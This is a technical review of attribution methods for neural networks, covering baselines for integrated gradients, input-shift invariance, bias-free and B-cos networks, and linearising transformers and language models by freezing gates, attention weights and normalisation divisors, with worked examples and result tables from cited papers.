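Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that zero may be an arbitrary result of how someone encoded the data, which is a different reason to distrust scores measured from it. They add a constant vector m to every input and compensate in the first layer by changing each unit's bias from b to b − w·m, where w is the unit's weight vector. The weighted sums stay the same, so the new network produces the same output for each shifted input as the old network did for the original. They argue that the attribution should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

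In the small network, a shift of (1, 1) changes unit A's bias from −1 to −3 and leaves unit B's at +2, because B subtracts one feature from the other. The input (2, 1) becomes (3, 2):

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (6, 1) | (9, 2) |
| Offset | −1 | −5 |

The model behaves exactly as before, but the feature scores total 4 more and the offset is 4 lower. In general, the new offset is b − w·m, where w is now the network's gradient. If any weight is nonzero, a suitable shift can set the offset to any value, including zero. So the size of the offset depends partly on where the encoding puts zero. This complicates methods that treat the offset as a fixed quantity to divide among features or assign to neurons.

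Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network for MNIST digits, first with pixel values from 0 to 1 and then with values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset, because that value moves with the shift.

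"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" then uses a picture as the shift. If the shift is m = ŝ/∇f(x) − x, calculated pixel by pixel, gradient × input returns any chosen map ŝ. For example, shifting the small network's inputs by (−1.67, 4) gives the scores (1, 5). For a digit, the paper uses a hand-drawn cat and limits the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stays visible. Gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline all showed a cat as the explanation for the digit. Only PatternAttribution did not, because this version of deep Taylor decomposition calculates its root points from how the inputs vary together in the data, which doesn't change when the same shift is added to every example.

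A good defense of integrated gradients is that a baseline meant to represent black should shift with the data. The cat shift gives each pixel its own new zero, so an image that was entirely black now looks like a faint cat. If the baseline receives the same shift, the line from baseline to input passes through the same activations as before, and the scores are identical. In the small network, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along with the input gives (4.67, 0.33) again, while leaving it at (0, 0) gives (5.4, −0.4). The test is therefore a much weaker objection to baselines defined by what they represent than to baselines defined as numbers. This defense applies to gradient × input only if that method also subtracts a baseline.

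Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but they don't consider it a general solution. They are also right that a cat is easy to notice. People might not notice a distortion of the same size in audio or text.

### Choosing a baseline

Everything now depends on the baseline. These are the integrated gradients scores for the small network at (2, 1) with four of them:

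| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 4.67 and 0.33 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| (−0.5, 2) | 0 | 7.14 and −1.14 | 6 |

*Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecule classifiers, similarly justifies its all-zero baseline on the grounds that none of its networks detects a pattern there. But the last two rows of the table show that a zero output at the baseline doesn't determine the scores. *Axiomatic Attribution* also warns that a tiny, carefully designed adversarial change to a picture of a microscope can make the output for "elephant" zero. If that picture is used as the baseline, its artefacts could appear in the explanation. The paper therefore also recommends that the baseline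 contain no signal, like a black image.

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, as x₂ does in two rows of the table. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* that a black baseline therefore favours white pixels and neglects black ones, even when the black pixels make up the object. They consider using a baseline that differs from the input by the same amount at every pixel, but note that this usually has little effect on the output, so there is almost no change to attribute.

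Another approach is to choose the comparison an expert would make. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) rejects a zero baseline because no heart produces a constant zero signal, and cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest. It uses a resting recording as the baseline, shifted in time to best match the recording being explained. Without this shift, a peak in one could line up with a trough in the other and produce meaningless scores. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) draws the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. Its inputs are learned vectors rather than pixels, and a zero vector might carry an unintended meaning.

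*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts it as an advantage that such baselines make the question explicit. It also shows why experts may disagree. Weather and climate models could be compared with the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same model. An overall average may be a state that never occurs. I expect these comparisons to give different scores, which could all be correct because they answer different questions.

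When no single reference input stands out, one can average over many. As *FRInGe* (2026) summarises it, expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data themselves, which makes the scores more stable. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly average over shuffled copies of each DNA sequence. The average still depends on the data used, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overstating the importance of irrelevant background.

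A different path can also reduce the dependence on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path that brings in coarse structure before fine detail. On 500 ImageNet images, it compared three baselines using DiffID, a measure of explanation quality for which higher is better:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Spectral version |
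|---|---|---|
| Black (zero) | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.304 | 0.314 |

Changing only the baseline almost doubled the result for ordinary integrated gradients, and the common default of zero gave the worst result. The two methods were nearly equal with the blurred baseline, which means much of the new path's advantage on this test came from working better with a poor baseline.

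Many tests of attribution methods also need a baseline, to fill in the pixels they remove. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of this baseline affects how methods rank, even for linear models. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods when the test replaces pixels with zero, but other methods are optimal when it replaces them with uniform noise. A zero baseline's good score on a test that fills with zeros is therefore weak evidence that zero is the right baseline for attribution.

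## Training networks without bias parameters

The methods described so far change the explanation and leave the network as it is. Another option is to train a network without constants, so there is no offset. The argument for this is that the problem lies in the model, because feature scores can't account for the whole output without an arbitrary rule or a baseline when part of that output comes from a constant. Removing the constants may make the network less accurate.

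### Homogeneity and Euler's theorem

A function is homogeneous of degree d if multiplying its input by any positive number k multiplies its output by kᵈ. A ReLU network without bias parameters is homogeneous of degree one because multiplying any layer's input by k also multiplies that layer's output by k, as shown in the derivation of full-gradients.

Euler's theorem says that a homogeneous function satisfies

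∇f(x)·x = d·f(x)

wherever it has a gradient. Full-gradients use the case d = 1, in which the gradient × input scores add up to exactly the output. The general proof is the same: differentiate f(kx) = kᵈ·f(x) with respect to k and set k = 1.

In a bias-free ReLU network, gradient × input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves a more general result for homogeneous functions of any degree d ≥ 1. The gradient at kx is kᵈ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, so the average gradient along the line from zero to x is 1/d times the gradient at x. Integrated gradients therefore equals gradient × input divided by d. For example, the product x₁x₂ has degree two. At (2, 3), gradient × input gives 6 and 6, while integrated gradients gives 3 and 3, which add up to the product.

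Bias-free networks with leaky ReLUs, average or max pooling, and skip connections are also homogeneous of degree one, because scaling the input to any of these operations by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Networks with sigmoid units aren't homogeneous. In a classifier, the results apply to the logits, not to the probabilities after softmax.

Without its bias parameters, the small network becomes

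f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Without the biases, the output at (2, 1) is 2·3 + 1 = 7, the gradient is still (3, 1), and gradient × input still gives (6, 1). These scores now sum to the output, but only because the output has changed from 6 to 7. The output has also changed from 3 to 6 at (0, 3) and from 1 to 0 at (0, 0). Deleting the biases of a trained network therefore makes the attributions exact for a different function from the one the network learned. The network has to be trained without biases from the start, or at least trained further after they are removed.

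A ReLU network without bias parameters can't represent some functions, however long it is trained. With a single input feature x, its output is one straight line on each side of zero, so it can't output zero for small positive values and a nonzero value for x > 1. Multiplying an image's pixel values by a positive constant multiplies every class score by the same constant, so a bias-free classifier gives an image and a fainter copy of it the same label.

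Even when the scores sum exactly to the output, they may not divide it sensibly among the features. For example, a bias-free ReLU network can compute the larger of two features, and gradient × input then assigns the whole output to the larger one. The scores are (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1) but (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). Removing the biases therefore doesn't prevent a tiny change in the input from moving all the credit from one feature to the other.

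### Accuracy without biases

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, with and without bias parameters. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones. They also measured the average relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
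|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. The losses in accuracy are also small, which Hesse and colleagues call somewhat surprising, but ResNet-50's error rate still rises from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth. Their ResNet-50 was a variant designed to train without normalisation layers, so it had none of the constants that batch normalisation adds.

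Other results are less encouraging. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, trained conventional networks without biases in either the convolutional or the normalisation layers, as a comparison for their own architecture. Their figures imply that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.6 percentage points for ResNet-50, 5.7 for DenseNet-161 and 7.3 for ResNet-101, although they conclude that biases bring only minor improvements. The losses don't follow a clear pattern, since the deeper DenseNet-201 lost only 1.6 points. I suspect some of these networks trained badly under a recipe designed for networks with biases, in which case better tuning might recover part of the loss. These results support Hesse and colleagues' recommendation to test the particular network before removing its biases.

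A network without bias parameters must output zero when its input is zero. In a classifier, this only means that every class gets the same score, but a model that predicts temperatures in degrees Celsius could be badly wrong. Training without biases also fixes the attribution baseline at zero, so features close to zero tend to get low attribution scores. In image classifiers that subtract the average colour from every pixel, zero represents that colour rather than black.

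Removing the biases partly answers the objection that zero is arbitrary. In the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, a change in the first layer's biases compensates for the shift. A bias-free network has no biases to adjust, so moving the zero point changes what it computes. Zero therefore has a special role in the network, although whoever encoded the data still chose what zero represents.

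Homogeneity can also help a network stay accurate when image contrast falls. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the ImageNet images, the ordinary AlexNet became much less accurate, but the bias-free version's accuracy did not change. The bias-free network's confidence must still have fallen, because smaller logits give more even probabilities after softmax.

### Using attributions during training

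For Hesse and colleagues, the main practical benefit of removing bias parameters is that attributions are faster to compute. This speeds up training with an attribution prior, which is an extra term in the training objective that favors attributions of a certain kind, such as ones that exclude an image's background. Such training computes attributions at every step. Integrated gradients requires many gradients for each input, but in a bias-free network one gradient gives the same scores.

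One experiment used a US health survey of 13,000 people to predict who would still be alive ten years later. It used 200 datasets of 100 people each, drawn from the survey, to imitate a shortage of data. The prior favoured concentrating attributions on a few of the 118 input features, which should help the network generalise from so little data. Among the methods that use a single gradient, gradient × input on the bias-free network gave the best predictions. Expected gradients, which averages over many baselines, needed about 32 reference samples to match it and did slightly better with more. On a ResNet-50, computing expected gradients with 32 samples made each training step about 130 times slower.

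This is a good argument for removing biases when attributions are part of training. It matters much less to someone who wants to explain a few hundred predictions and has the compute for the extra gradients.

### B-cos networks

A complete explanation can still be unreadable. The weights that a ReLU network effectively applies to an image often look like noise, even when weights times pixels add up to the output. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, try to solve both problems with a different kind of unit. It has no bias parameter and computes

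B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input aligns with ŵ. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. B is a number chosen before training, usually 2. With B = 1 the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B shrinks the unit's response to inputs that align poorly with its weights. This makes the unit nonlinear, so the network can do without activation functions.

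Once the input is known, the cosine is just a number, and the unit multiplies the input by the weight vector |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹·ŵ. A layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix W̃. The whole network is a chain of these matrices, which collapses into one:

f(x) = W̃_L ⋯ W̃₂W̃₁x = W(x)·x

W(x) has one row per class. Multiplying each entry in a row by its corresponding feature gives that feature's contribution to the class score, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. W(x) differs for each input because the cosines differ.

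A B-cos counterpart of the small network has a unit A with weights in the direction (1, 1) and a unit B with weights in the direction (1, −1). Suppose the B-cos parameter B is 2 and the output layer adds the two units' outputs with ordinary weights of 2 and 1. At the input (2, 1), the cosine is 0.95 for unit A and 0.32 for unit B, so their outputs are 2.01 and 0.22. An ordinary weighted sum with the same unit-length weights would give 2.12 and 0.71, so unit B, which is poorly aligned with the input, loses most of its response. The combined weights on the two inputs are (1.57, 1.12), so the inputs contribute 3.13 and 1.12, which add up to the network's output of 4.25.

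The gradient differs from W(x) because it also accounts for how the cosines change with the input. Scaling the input leaves all angles the same, so this network is homogeneous of degree one and Euler's theorem applies. Gradient × input therefore also adds up to 4.25, but it gives 2.86 for x₁ and 1.39 for x₂. Both explanations add up exactly to the output without an offset, yet they assign different contributions to x₂. Using W(x) means treating the cosines as fixed, and the lack of an offset doesn't justify that choice.

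The justification has to come from the alignment of weights with inputs. A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if its weights point in the input's direction. Training rewards a high score on the correct class, which the network can reach only if the weights in every layer line up with what images of that class contain, so the rows of W(x) come to resemble the objects. A unit in a ReLU network can raise its output simply by having larger weights, so training doesn't push its weights to align with the input in this way.

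Böhle and colleagues tested the effect with a grid pointing game. They put nine images of different classes into a three-by-three grid, explained the score for one class, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the image of that class. Larger values of B increased this share but slightly reduced accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5. On ImageNet, the accuracy of their B-cos versions of four standard networks ranged from 0.6 points above the originals to 1.9 points below. Training and running the B-cos versions took up to 60% longer.

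### Converting a trained network

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases, apart from details such as the scaling of the weights. The method sets B to 2 and the biases to zero in one step, then trains the network further so that it adapts. Changing them gradually also worked, but the benefit didn't clearly justify the extra effort.

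This table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for some of their networks. The last column is for the original network after the same amount of extra training:

| Network | Original | Converted | Original, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
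| ViT-Ti (small vision transformer) | 70.3% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| ViT-L (large vision transformer) | 75.8% | 75.5% | 75.7% |

Arya and colleagues point out that five of their twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with networks that were trained further without conversion. Against these, conversion lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve cases, by at most 2.8 points. The newer ResNet-50 had the worst-looking result, a drop of 3.6 points from the original, but further training without conversion lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points, so the training recipe caused most of the drop.

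They also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using ImageNet pictures as training data. Its accuracy fell only from 60% to 59% on ImageNet, but from 54% to 37% on recognising car models. A general-purpose model can evidently lose abilities that the conversion data don't cover.

Their experiments help to separate the two ingredients of B-cos networks. These are scores from the grid pointing game, where attribution spread evenly over the grid would get 11%:

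| Network | B = 1 | B = 2, biases kept | B = 2, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 46.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 45.8% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 46.1% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.4% | 86.9% | 91.2% |

The B = 1 figures come from a separate series of single runs, which appears to have used no biases. If so, removing the biases without adding alignment gives poor maps in every case. With alignment, removing the biases made a large difference for ResNet-18 and little for the others. The game's score depends only on where the positive attribution falls. A network with biases can score 92.6% while its map leaves out a large part of the class score, so the table gives little information about completeness.

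Constants in the normalisation layers also matter. When Arya and colleagues restored the subtraction of the stored mean in the batch normalisation layers of the converted ResNet-18, accuracy hardly changed (71.0% instead of 71.5%), but the pointing-game score fell from 86.8% to 28.8%. Deleting only the parameters that the software labels "bias" would leave this mean in place.

### Image generators and graphs

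Some networks need constants. A vision transformer, for example, uses a learned vector to encode the position of each image patch. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that these vectors make their explanations of vision transformers incomplete, although they found no harm to the attribution maps.

The problem is bigger in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (Bernold, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) presents a diffusion model whose images can be explained by the words of the prompt. The network also receives the noisy image and the number of the current step, and these inputs act as biases in an explanation that covers only the prompt. Many samplers also add fresh noise after each step, which is another constant with respect to the prompt, but deterministic samplers do not.

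Bernold and colleagues' model outputs each colour value r together with 1 − r, so the two should add up to 1, and a shortfall shows that something is missing. When they rebuilt a picture of a penguin from the prompt's contributions alone, it came out too dark because the offset was missing. They then divided each value by the sum of its pair, and the result closely matched the generated image. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures the relevant computation, but the division removes any sign of how much is missing. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.2 and the prompt accounts for only half of each, the rebuilt values are 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2 again. The test therefore shows that the prompt's contributions have the right proportions, but not that they are complete. The model also produced worse images than a conventional one.

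Graph networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, are an easier case. Each item repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) show in *B-cos GNNs* that if the items combine this information by adding it up, the whole network still reduces to one input-dependent matrix, so the prediction splits exactly into contributions from each atom. They report small losses in accuracy. When the connections have their own features, such as the type of chemical bond, the network adds these to the atoms' values. The atoms' contributions alone then no longer add up to the prediction, so the explanation must also count the bonds as inputs.

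### Rebuilding a bias from the input

A network without bias parameters can still compute something that works like a bias if it has an input that is always the same. For example, a feature that always equals 1, multiplied by a weight of −3, has the same effect as a bias of −3.

B-cos image classifiers have such a constant in their input. They encode each pixel with six channels: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these. Each colour channel and its complement sum to 1, so equal weights on the two produce a constant. Böhle and colleagues added the extra channels because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute to a class score. The extra channels also allow the network to distinguish a dark colour from a bright one by the direction of the pixel's vector alone.

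The small network shows what this does to an explanation. Give it a third input, x̄₁ = 1 − x₁. It can then compute its original function without any bias parameters:

f = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x̄₁) + ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 2x̄₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x̄₁)

At (2, 1) the output is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, as in the original. If we add the gradient × input score of x̄₁ to that of x₁, the features get 5 and 1, so the old offset of −1 has gone entirely to x₁. If the network had built its constants from x₂ and 1 − x₂ instead, the scores would be 6 and 0. Both versions compute the same function as the network with biases, and in both the scores sum exactly to the output. The offset is still divided arbitrarily, but training now determines the division, and the explanation doesn't show that other divisions were possible.

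A B-cos unit with B = 2 can only approximate a constant this way. With equal weights on r and 1 − r, its output stays between 0.5 and 0.71 for every possible value of r.

Böhle and colleagues found in their 2023 paper that some B-cos networks rebuilt biases from the edges of the image. In a ResNet-18, the top edge added a large positive amount to every class score, and the network then used the object in the picture to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Subtracting the average explanation over all classes removed the common part and left a sensible map. The team preferred to change the training targets so that the network no longer gained from pushing the scores of wrong classes far below zero, and the maps then focused on the objects.

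Such a map is arguably still truthful if the network derives its constant from the top edge of the image, because altering that edge would change the output, and someone checking the model should know that. This argument fails for the colour pairs. No change to a pixel can alter the sum of r and 1 − r, so the map attributes to the pixel a constant that the pixel cannot influence.

In converted networks, Arya and colleagues subtract the average from all six channels, which turns each pair into a value and its negative. With equal weights, the two cancel out instead of adding up to a constant. These networks are about as accurate as ones with biases, so they don't need the constant from the colour pairs, though they could still get one elsewhere. Hesse and colleagues suspect that their bias-free networks learned to average over a layer to make up for the missing biases, but they didn't test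 this. It is plausible, because the average strength of thousands of activations probably varies little from one photograph to the next. In a homogeneous network, such a substitute can't be a true constant, because it halves when the contrast of the image halves. That would explain how these networks can have something like thresholds and still be unaffected by changes in contrast.

The input features in the health survey may contain exact constants. They are one-hot encoded, so an attribute such as sex has one column for each possible value, and exactly one of those columns is 1. The columns for each attribute therefore add up to 1, unless preprocessing dropped or rescaled some of them. Removing the biases barely changed accuracy on this dataset, but that is weak evidence that biases are unimportant if the network could rebuild them from these constants.

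B-cos classifiers also keep one explicit constant, which they add to every class score before converting the scores to probabilities. In the 2023 version, it is about −6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which gives every class a probability of 0.1% when the input contributes nothing. The constant is the same for every class and every image, so it doesn't affect which class wins. The explanation covers the score before this addition, so explaining the probability requires including the constant.

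Averaging each pixel's contribution over many unrelated images would be a simple check for a rebuilt bias. Objects appear in different places, so their contributions should spread out, while a constant that the network always takes from the same edge would stand out. In graph networks, one would check features that hardly vary between graphs. Groß and colleagues turned handwritten digits into graphs and found contributions from the empty corners of the image, which they traced to the features that encode position. Those features are nearly the same for every digit, so the contributions may be another rebuilt bias.

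## Rewriting a trained network so that no offset remains

Few people who want to explain a large language model can afford to retrain it without constants, but they can leave the network unchanged and linearise it differently. Modern networks often multiply a signal by a factor computed from the same input, such as a gate, an attention weight or the reciprocal of a standard deviation. If each factor is held fixed at its value for the current input, only weighted sums and added constants remain. Explanations of B-cos networks already hold the cosines fixed in this way. Researchers call this freezing the factors, or detaching them, after the PyTorch command that stops gradients from passing through a value.

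### Gates and normalisation layers

SiLU, also called Swish, is an activation function that many language models use in place of ReLU. It multiplies its input by a gate, SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where the sigmoid σ rises from 0 to 1. At z = 1, the gate is 0.731 and so is the output. The two linearisations described earlier give different results there:

- The tangent has a slope of 0.928, so its offset is 0.731 − 0.928 = −0.197.
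- The line from the origin has a slope of 0.731 and no offset.

The tangent is steeper because raising z also opens the gate further. Freezing the gate leaves out this second effect and gives the line from the origin.

Arras and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to LRP's practice of passing relevance through an activation function unchanged. The method suits functions that return zero at zero, such as SiLU. The sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the frozen slope f(z)/z would be about 50.

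RMSNorm, a normalisation layer common in recent language models, is a more extreme case. It divides a list of values by its root mean square. Apart from the effect of the small guard constant, doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, as with layer normalisation, so the gradient × input scores sum to zero and the entire output is offset.

For example, the list (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.849, 1.131). These are two explanations of the first output, 0.849:

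| | Weights | Scores | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.181 and −0.136 | 0.543 and −0.543 | 0.849 |
| Divisor frozen | 0.283 and 0 | 0.849 and 0 | 0 |

With the divisor frozen at 3.54, the layer just multiplies each value by 0.283, and the offset disappears.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, a method for vision transformers, give a formula that covers both cases. They write a layer as f(x) = L(x)·x + B, where L(x) contains the gates and other factors, and B is a bias parameter. By the product rule, the derivative is L(x) plus a second term, V(x), which describes how L itself changes with the input. Substituting this into the definition of the offset gives

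f(x) − ∇f(x)·x = B − V(x)·x

For SiLU at x = 1, V(x) is 0.928 − 0.731 = 0.197 and B is zero, so the offset is −0.197. Freezing the changing factors removes V(x) and every implicit bias that comes from them, but the bias parameter B remains.

### Conservation in attention heads

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads from the tokens, y = Σ pᵢxᵢ. The tokens also affect the weights pᵢ, because softmax computes them from how well each token matches the query. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient × input counts the tokens' effects through both the values and the weights, so its scores usually don't add up to the relevance the head received. For centred inputs, they prove that the difference depends on twice the covariance between the attention logits and the values.

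Take two tokens with values 1 and −1 and a query of 1, and let each logit be the token's value times the query. Softmax gives the tokens weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.762:

| | Gradient × input | Attention weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Second token | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Query | 0.42 | 0 |
| Total | 1.60 | 0.76 |

The gradient × input scores add up to more than twice the output. The excess of 0.84 is twice the covariance, which is 0.42 here. (The values in this example are not centred, but the formula still holds.)

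Ali and colleagues argue that such errors distort the comparison between different parts of the model. If one head passes back twice the relevance it received and another passes back half, the tokens the first head attends to will look too important. Layer normalisation passes back only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance it receives, where ε is the guard constant. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that is about one part in 100,000. Some relevance survives because a transformer's skip connections carry values around these layers, but it mostly reflects the paths that avoid normalisation.

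One solution is to freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers, then run ordinary gradient × input. This takes a few extra commands and typically runs faster than without freezing, because there is less to differentiate. In tests that added or removed parts of texts, images and molecules, it beat existing methods on most tasks. All other layers use the ordinary gradient, so a curved activation function such as GELU, a close relative of SiLU, keeps its implicit bias.

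### A language model as one matrix per token

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes the activation functions as well. His method fixes three kinds of factor at their values for the current text:

- the divisor in every RMSNorm layer
- the gate in every activation function
- the attention weights that softmax produces

In Llama 3, the feedforward layers use SwiGLU, which computes SiLU(Wx) and Zx with two weight matrices and multiplies the results entry by entry. Golden freezes the whole SiLU(Wx) branch, so only Zx still varies with x. The method also requires linear layers without bias parameters, and many open models meet this requirement.

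The model's final vector, from which it computes the scores for the next token, then becomes

y = Σ Jᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector that represents input token i, and Jᵢ is a matrix for that token. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports a relative error of about one part in a million on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 when the computer stores numbers with 32 bits. With 16 bits, the error was about one in a thousand. With 64 bits, the later version brings it below 10⁻¹³. Since the error shrinks as the precision increases, it must be almost entirely rounding. The ordinary gradient came nowhere near reproducing the output.

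Golden interprets the matrices using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Some input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but others had no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions became readable only in the later layers, and clear concepts appeared by layer 25.

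The matrices are also dominated by very few directions. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a matrix with strengths of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02 even though it uses three directions. Each text also has its own matrices, so even if one direction dominates for each text, the model may use a great many directions overall.

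In a pilot experiment, Golden used the matrices to change models' output. He computed them at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to a new text and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B's continuation placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations. The results do suggest that the matrices' output directions represent the concept. But a matrix with one dominant direction maps almost any input onto that direction, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the matrices describe how the model uses its input words.

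### Results on vision transformers

*LibraGrad* traces the poor performance of gradient-based explanations on vision transformers to multiplication and division. Gradient × input counts a product twice, as in the earlier example of 2 × 3. For a quotient such as 6/3 = 2, the scores cancel, because the numerator gets 2 and the denominator gets −2. *LibraGrad* therefore treats denominators, attention weights and the gates of activation functions as constants when it computes gradients. Where a layer multiplies two branches, as SwiGLU does, the method halves the gradient through each. The contributions of the features and the bias parameters then add up to the output.

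The correction works with any method that uses gradients. These are average scores for a medium-sized vision transformer on 1,000 images from each of four datasets. The test hides the parts of the image that a method ranks highest and measures how much the predictions suffer, so higher is better:

| Method | Ordinary gradients | With *LibraGrad* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| XGradCAM+ | 41.9 | 59.4 |
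| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

Random rankings scored 26.9. On one of the four datasets, a collection of X-rays, the score for gradient × input fell from 25.5 to 21.6, although the paper describes the improvement as universal. The rules of Ali and colleagues averaged 33.9, less than uncorrected gradient × input.

These results are poor evidence that completeness itself improves explanations. Corrected gradient × input, the method whose scores and bias terms together add up to the output, gained only 1.1 points. The methods that gained the most also use gradients from hidden layers. For FullGrad+, the best of them, the total exceeds the output even after the correction. More likely, freezing helps by stopping some layers from dominating others when a method combines their maps.

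DAVE starts from the same frozen weights but drops V(x) for a different reason. A factor can stay almost constant while its derivative is large. Suppose L(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x). Near x = 1, L stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the derivative of L(x)·x swings between about −9 and 11. A small ripple in a gate or an attention weight can therefore dominate the gradient even though it barely affects the output.

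Wróbel and colleagues found that the frozen weights alone still produce grid-like patterns because vision transformers cut images into patches. They therefore compute the weights for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotate the results back and average them. They then multiply the averaged weights by the pixel values to get the final map. The averaged weights generally no longer reproduce the output for the original image exactly.

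One of their tests checks whether the point with the highest attribution lies in the correct region:

| Model | Gradient × input | Best other method | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.7% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| DeiT-B | 30.3% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| DeiT-III-B | 30.0% | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| DINO-B | 33.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

A second measure was the share of attribution inside the box around the object. DAVE had the highest share on three of the models, but on ViT-B it scored 78.6%, behind another method's 80.8%. It also had the flattest curves when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels first.

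These figures combine the effects of freezing and averaging. The B-cos vision transformers in the same paper help separate the two, because their built-in explanations already use frozen weights. DAVE raised one of these models' scores from 79.7% to 84.0%, probably because of averaging. For the ordinary models, freezing may have contributed more, but the table can't show how much.

### Biases that survive freezing

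Freezing doesn't change the explanation of the small network, because its gates are the ReLU masks, which are already constant within a linear region. The scores are still 6 and 1, and the offset is still −1. The same is true of any bias parameter in a transformer that adds to the signal directly. *LibraGrad* keeps separate entries for these constants, and DAVE keeps B in its formula for each layer but leaves it out of the final map.

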